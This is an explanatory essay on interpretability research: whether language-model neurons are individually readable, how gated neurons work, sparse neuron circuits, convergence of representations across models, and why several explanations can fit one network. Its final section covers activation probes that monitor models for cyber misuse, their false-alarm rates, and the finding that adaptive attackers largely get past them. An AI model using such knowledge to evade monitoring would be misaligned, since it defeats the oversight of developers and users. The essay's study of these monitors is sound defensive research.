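The standard example of a polysemantic neuron was one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that if most neurons are like this, researchers have to convert the activations into another form before they can read a network's algorithm.

Two projects from 2023 suggested that nearly all neurons in language models are unreadable on their own. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

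Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, so an account of one layer's neurons might not apply to another's. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron would show which facts a model had stored.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, which was the leading explanation for polysemanticity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, F for French text and S for sport. If the neurons compute F + S and F − S, both respond to both features. Yet there are only as many features as dimensions, so there is no superposition, and adding the two activations gives 2F. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that a layer has more features than dimensions.

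### How a gated neuron works

A simple neuron applies an activation function to one weighted sum of the residual stream. The Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which multiply two such sums:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the vector the layer reads from the stream, and g and u are lists of weights. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, and the second determines the sign.

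| g · h | u · h | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream, so whatever the input, it can only move the stream in the direction of w or the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, separately because different inputs produce them and they have opposite effects.

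The inputs that activate a neuron can look much more confusing than its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes the same word, "John", in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix hacking with the Bible, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention John at all. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w.

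### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata proposes in the essay, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable parts, and that researchers can study them directly without first untangling them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so the claim has commercial value. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

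The essay attributes much of the apparent muddle in InceptionV1 to weak tools, such as generating an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. In a Chinese article on the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, 高 (2026) explains that the network had trained on so many cats and dogs that the generated images picked up whiskers and fur even when a neuron responded to something else. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron.

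They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spreading jets of a fireboat, while balls, round faces and wheels suppress it. If so, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron and a plain circle should suppress it, even though neither drawing contains a cat or a car.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata says the team now thinks these neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. In the original account, later neurons would recover the car feature by reading the right combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says that nothing in the network does this, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

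The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Smaller versions used a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

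A further experiment cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the layer. 高 reports that all ten neurons were readable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things into the same neuron.

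This tests superposition only indirectly. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, networks used superposition only for rarely active features. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, so the theory predicts little superposition in the layer that detects them. Language has far more rare features, so language models are the harder test.

### Nine tenths of neuron poles

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

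Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 高's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would find the combination arbitrary.

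A chain of associations can connect almost anything. Rapeseed and broccoli are also botanical relatives, so a person could explain the same neuron differently. A plausible story about a finished neuron is therefore weak evidence. Watching the branches appear in order during training is much better evidence, and Cammarata reports seeing this pattern wherever the growth was visible. It would also help to know how often people find a plausible link between randomly chosen concepts, much as Heap and colleagues compared dictionaries with ones from random networks.

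Cammarata says the figure of 90 per cent also depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a connection the team's tool missed because it used only earlier text. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

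The percentage also depends on whether poles or neurons are counted. If 90 per cent of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two different jobs, one for each sign. The comparison with 1.7 per cent in 2023 is also loose, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

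### How many neurons a prediction needs

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model hardly uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each feed-forward layer into many small blocks, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

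If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen by 0.058, and the probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6 per cent on average. Most of the effect therefore comes from strong activations, though weak ones matter a little. Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range of observed values. This gives some reason to focus on strong activations when describing a neuron.

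*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and suggests that the result is an oversimplification. It allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, which means they have no router and run every neuron on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed more neurons in total.

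| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons involved in processing a single token. Software can process the labels faster, but it would still have to condense them into an explanation a person could follow.

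The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same limit.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. An expert's neurons activate most strongly on only a few different tokens, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

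The study counts how many neurons a prediction needs. Despite its title, it doesn't refute the claim that most poles have one main job, because a model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. The same group plans a separate study of the 90 per cent figure.

### Testing the labels

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's role by its place in the network's circuits. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar cases into "modes." Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

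They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each, and they tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the deleted neuron recovered 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to restore.
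- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy to pass. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a vague description such as "American places" would do nearly as well as an exact one. Simulation is more demanding because it requires the right strength at the right token, and researchers can measure how much the errors affect the network. The writing test is also demanding, since a description based on a coincidence in the original texts would probably fail on new ones. But all three tests are most informative about a neuron's strongest activations, which are the easiest to describe.

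Shone and Dunlap asked whether neurons add more than one concept to the residual stream at a time. Using the J-lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes more likely, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. The lens has entries only for single tokens, so it could miss a second concept that takes several words to express.

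This result is hard to reconcile with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported Shone and Dunlap's work. The earlier paper describes neurons as polysemantic because each one contributes to several features of the computation in ways that depend on the context. Model size may explain some of the difference. The paper studied a tiny one-layer model, and the neurons with a median score of 0 in 2023 also came from a one-layer model. In a model with few neurons and no later layers to resolve ambiguities, each neuron may have to serve several functions.

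### Facts and circuits

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors from one layer to another and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes sense, since all the layers share one residual stream. A researcher who learns what a vector means in one layer can therefore often reuse that knowledge in another.

Experiments confirmed that facts are spread across neurons, since researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still read the paths that led to the answer. Storing facts as combinations of neurons also means a model can hold more facts than it has neurons, even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Ten neurons, for example, form 120 different groups of three.

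In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small groups of neurons could account for a whole behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "have" than "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to find the neurons that most influenced this difference, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

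To test a set of neurons C, they fixed every other neuron at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the whole model's preference for the correct verb, m(C) is its preference when only the neurons in C work normally, and m(∅) is its preference when none do. If these values are 4, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, holding the neurons in C constant and letting the rest work normally. If C contains everything important, the preference should disappear.

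About 100 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Dictionary features did no better in circuits of the same size. They also introduce reconstruction errors that nobody can interpret, which neurons avoid because they are part of the model itself.

Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because they measured neurons at the feed-forward layer's output, after its last set of weights has mixed them together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on individual neurons but not on the mixed output. A more accurate method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries.

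They then repeated the experiment in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, such as identifying the state from the city, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

These circuits are tiny compared with the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for each token, but the two counts measure different things. The circuits cover only the choice between "have" and "has", whereas predicting ordinary text also requires the right topic, tone, facts and spelling, all of which affect the loss. The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, so they don't explain how attention carries information from the subject to the verb.

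### From labelled parts to an understood computation

Many of the objections to Cammarata's essay concern how far describing neurons is from understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several that MIT Technology Review collected. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture.

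Potts made the criticism before Goodfire published its technical results. Goodfire measured parts of the hunch, but its results leave unresolved the second half of the objection, that the hard problems remain as hard as before. Hilton was estimating something that researchers have no agreed way to measure. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90 per cent figure, because Hilton's is about understanding the whole computation, while the 90 per cent figure is about whether each part has one main job.

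Even if we had a perfect label for every neuron, we wouldn't know which connections between neurons matter. Llama 3.1 8B has almost 460,000 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs in different layers. The earlier neuron in each pair can influence the later one through the residual stream.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers an account on which neurons can be clean while their connections stay tangled. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model working near its full capacity, but not in its neurons, for four reasons:

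1. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
2. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it saved.
4. A method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

The second reason fits the architecture, since far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If Linsefors is right, the vector one neuron adds slightly overlaps with the directions that thousands of unrelated neurons read. Many connections between well-labelled neurons would then be interference weights, which serve no purpose. Researchers would still have to separate these from the useful connections, as they do with dictionary features.

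Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another difficulty by returning to the field's original aims, which included anticipating what a model will do in situations its makers didn't expect. Researchers base a neuron's description on the texts they have tried, so a neuron that responds only to Colorado in ordinary text might respond to something else in an unusual prompt.

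Much about a model can remain to be worked out after its neurons have been labeled, as the months example shows. Simple descriptions of the 28 neurons that do most of Llama 3.1 8B's addition don't show that the model turns months into numbers before adding them. Feucht and colleagues had to copy activations between problems to find that out.

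## Whether there is one structure to find

Feucht and colleagues traced how one model adds months, but another model might do the same calculation differently, and another researcher might explain the same model differently. If separately trained networks end up with the same structure, it probably comes from the data or the task rather than from accidents of training. If several incompatible explanations of a single network all pass the usual tests, passing those tests doesn't show that an explanation is right.

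### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because their layers differ in size and their axes are arbitrary. They compare relations between inputs instead. For each network they build a table of similarities

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the network's vector for input x. Rotating the whole space leaves this table unchanged.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

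To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. If three of those captions belong to any of those ten pictures, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

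Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16. At that score, which is 16 times the chance level, the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical reason to expect different networks to converge. Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one text. Two pictures then occur close together as often as the matching texts do, so the co-occurrence score that puts the months on a circle is the same for both. Some training methods make the products of a network's vectors match this score, up to a constant, so a vision model and a language model trained this way would end up with the same table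 of products, up to a constant.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", the paper's own example. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data can learn representations that differ only by a rotation, if each network learns by matching two observations of the same scene. If it instead matches damaged copies of a single observation, its representation stays tied to that kind of data.

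### How well the convergence holds up

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole tables. After centring the two tables K and L, it computes

CKA = Σ K(i, j)L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this similarity score rises with a network's size even when the representations have nothing in common. Vectors with many dimensions overlap by chance when there are too few inputs to average it out. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

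To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5 per cent of the time. They then rescaled each real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. If τ is 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Better models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures differ in what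 they compare as well as in whether they are local or global.

Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the trend didn't continue in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) that the result depends on the captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Skill at mathematics problems didn't correlate significantly with agreement.

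With good captions, vision and language models agreed on slightly more than three in ten neighbours, while two models of the same kind agreed on about five in ten. These figures depend partly on how similarly a language model represents two captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that language models differ in this, and that correcting for it changes which models look most aligned.

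Networks can have similar representations without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. CKA is easily inflated, and this result shows that a high score means little unless it is compared with the score for untrained models.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

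A stronger test is whether the shared shape is distinctive enough to translate one model's vectors into another's. Translation is fairly easy when some matching examples are known. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, so separately trained networks can be compared without retraining.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings from one model to another without any matching examples. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a passage. They trained the translator on a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, all of different texts. Training rewarded it for producing vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, for recovering the original vector after translating it to the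 other model and back, and for preserving the similarities between texts.

They then gave the translator new texts and looked for the closest match to each translation among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. For pairs of text models built on different base networks, the closest match came from the right text 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero. This wouldn't work if the two models merely had similar average statistics.

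Jha and colleagues test a narrower claim than Huh and colleagues' in one respect, because it covers only networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. Translations to or from CLIP, which was also trained on images, had success rates from about zero to 72 per cent. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the success rate fell to 1 per cent for some pairs of text models. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Failed attempts are weak evidence against a shared shape, since the search may have missed it.

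### The same answers from different insides

The task doesn't force networks to share a geometry. Suppose a network receives an object's size and brightness and must output its size. One neuron that computes max(size, 0), with an output weight of 1, is enough. Adding two neurons that both compute max(10 × brightness, 0), with output weights 1 and −1, doesn't change the network's function because their contributions cancel.

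| Object | Size | Brightness | Activations before | Activations after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | (1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | (1) | (1, 10, 10) | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | (0) | (0, 10, 10) | 0 |

Before the change, B's representation is identical to A's. Afterwards it is much closer to C's, and a researcher who looked only at the activations would conclude that the network mostly encodes brightness.

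A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its function unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a broad class of these symmetries affects activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For common activation functions, spare neurons widen the range of geometries a network can have while computing the same function, until the limits of that range no longer depend on the function. If researchers test few enough inputs, they can make a wide network's geometry correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any geometry they choose.

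One of Huh and colleagues' arguments is that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can serve them all. Harder tasks may leave fewer suitable functions, but extra neurons provide more ways to implement each one, which weakens the argument.

But training makes some of these ways more likely than others. The cancelling pair adds 10² + 10² + 1² + 1² = 202 to the sum of squared weights without improving anything, so weight decay would shrink it away. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and real training only approximates the smallest weights. Ordinary training can leave large differences, as in the networks that drew the same skull with and without internal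 symmetry.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same kind of sum can also use different algorithms. The network that adds on dials multiplies sines and cosines to add two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks instead use the point halfway between the two hands.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The midpoint between the 9 and the 5 on the rim lies halfway from the centre to the 7. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, the midpoint is the 1 itself. These two midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and so do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the clock face into slices like a pizza.

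The clock algorithm gives a candidate answer with angle C the score cos(A + B − C), where A and B are the angles of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm gives it

|cos((A − B) / 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the pizza algorithm is less sure when the hands are far apart.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
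| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The hands at 10 and 4 point in opposite directions, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can avoid this problem by using several dials that turn at different speeds, since numbers that are opposite on one dial needn't be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles, so comparing the input representations could miss the difference. *Convergence Without Understanding* likewise reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs in similar ways but disagree in their reasoning.

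### Two explanations of card shuffling

Researchers studying the same task can also disagree about what a network is doing. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. Mathematicians call this set of shuffles a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two elements of a group, such as the shuffles a and b, and output the element that results from combining them.

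They concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix ρ, multiply the matrices, and give each candidate answer c the score

trace( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Adding on a dial is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a different algorithm for the same problem. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth, the combined shuffle moves the top card to fifth. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

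A simple case shows how one network could seem to support both accounts. Each shuffle can be written as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 wherever it moves a card from one place to another and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two tables combines exactly the facts that the coset account uses. The trace counts the cards that a candidate answer puts in the right place, which is five for the correct shuffle and at most three for any other. A probe could therefore find the product of two tables in a network that only tracks cosets.

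In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations more strictly by trying to turn each one into a proof of the network's accuracy that takes less work than checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. A fuller explanation that drew on both yielded proofs of at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations were apparently incomplete, and the dispute was partly about which part of the mechanism to describe.

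### Too many circuits

Tiny networks allow a more systematic check, because researchers can list every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks that compute logical functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. They tried both of the field's main strategies. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and then look for it in the activations.

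Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. More than one algorithm also matched the network, and the same algorithm matched several parts of it.

jpughesanford (2025), in *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined*, gives an example in which one student reads an output neuron as an OR gate and another reads it as an AND gate. Both are right, given what they take the earlier neurons to represent. A simple way for this to happen is a neuron that is high whenever either of its two inputs is high, which makes it an OR gate. Someone who treats low activations as "yes" will see a neuron that says yes only when both inputs do, which makes it an AND gate.

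These kinds of ambiguity aren't equally worrying. The two gates are the same mechanism under different labels, and no experiment could separate them because they make identical predictions. Several working circuits may mean that the network has a backup, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Different algorithms that match one network are a problem if they imply different behaviour, but a logical function of two inputs has only four input combinations, which leaves few chances to tell the algorithms apart.

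### When any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction formalizes the intervention tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network. They choose a step in the algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the value at that step. They then change that value in both the algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs still agree. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm passes this test if the map can be any reversible function.

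The proof needs several assumptions, which are roughly these:

- The network and the algorithm give the same answers on the task.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- Every possible output can be reached from each layer by choosing suitable activations, with enough of them available to match the algorithm's states.

Suppose a network adds 2, 3 and 4, and we want to show that it first computes 2 + 3. Its activations identify all three numbers, so a flexible map can add 2 and 3 itself, whether or not the network ever does. If we test the claim by changing the 5 to 7, the algorithm's answer becomes 11. To pass, the map only has to produce activations that make the network answer 11. The same method would also seem to show that the network first computes 3 + 4.

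Sutter and colleagues also found in practice that, with non-linear maps, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for working out which person a sentence refers to, although the models couldn't do the task.

The proof doesn't apply to most of the experiments on Othello-GPT or on months, which used linear directions or copied activations. A linear map can't contain a whole algorithm as easily as a curved one can. But this defence assumes that networks encode the relevant steps linearly, and researchers don't always know in advance whether they do. If researchers allow curved maps because some features are curved, they need a reason to limit the maps' flexibility before the maps can match anything.

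### What narrows the choice

Simplicity is one possible reason to prefer one explanation over another. jpughesanford suggests that people favour explanations built from familiar parts that they can reuse elsewhere. A short map that works for months, hours and plain sums is more convincing than a separate complicated map for each. But simplicity depends on which parts count as basic, and trained networks needn't learn the simplest method. Simplicity also doesn't clearly favour the clock or the pizza method, since both are short.

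Predictions on new inputs better separate real rivals. On a single dial, the clock algorithm should give equal confidence to its answers for 1 + 1 and 9 + 5, while the pizza algorithm should give half as much to the second. Checking only the final answers, or stopping after finding a circle, would miss this difference. The test depends on knowing the rival, because researchers had little reason to examine how confidence varies with the distance between the numbers before anyone had described the pizza algorithm.

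Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined measure of how well an explanation fits a network. The clock and the pizza partly support this view, because once researchers specify the steps, they can show that one description is false of a particular network. Several descriptions can still be true of the same network, just as latitude and longitude or distance and bearing from a port can each correctly give a ship's position. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders can divide one curve at different points.

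Researchers can therefore reasonably say that they found the dials in the addition network, because the dial account predicts what happens when they remove particular frequencies, and a random network wouldn't pass the same tests. But the dials may not be the only correct description, and the next network may not use them in the same way. The evidence is weaker for a large language model, where researchers usually test one proposed mechanism on a few kinds of prompt. Such a result shows only that the model behaves as if it had that mechanism on those prompts, and another mechanism that nobody has thought of may fit just as well.

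## What follows for trusting and controlling models

Monitoring a language model, steering it, auditing it and guaranteeing its behaviour require increasing amounts of readable structure. To spot harmful conversations, a company needs only a property that a probe can decode. To change how the model behaves, it needs a direction that the model actually uses. An auditor checking for a trait nobody intended needs structure that someone can recognise without knowing in advance what to look for. Guaranteeing that the model will never take some action requires an account of everything that could affect the outcome.

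### Detecting harmful use and lies

Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe that detects when someone is using a language model for a cyberattack (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam at every token and keeps a running summary, so its score also reflects earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam has about 501 billion.

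The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations. On new conversations, it caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for a separate language model that read the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6 per cent when 64 people were using Beam at once. However, a language model supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the score measures how well the probe agrees with that model's reading of a written policy.

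Even a good monitor raises many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 93 per cent of those and flags 5 per cent of the rest raises about 50,000 alarms, of which 93 are correct. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because Alfano and colleagues set the threshold using harmless conversations that were hard to tell from attacks.

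Developers can reduce the problem by adding a second check. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system in which a probe clears conversations with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The same work addresses one reason probes fail on long inputs, which is that averaging scores across tokens dilutes a few high ones. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. A probe that uses the highest score instead of the average still gives 5. Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

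Neither project shows that probes stop attackers who adapt to them. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but the test didn't measure how attackers would respond to the probe. Google's researchers found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

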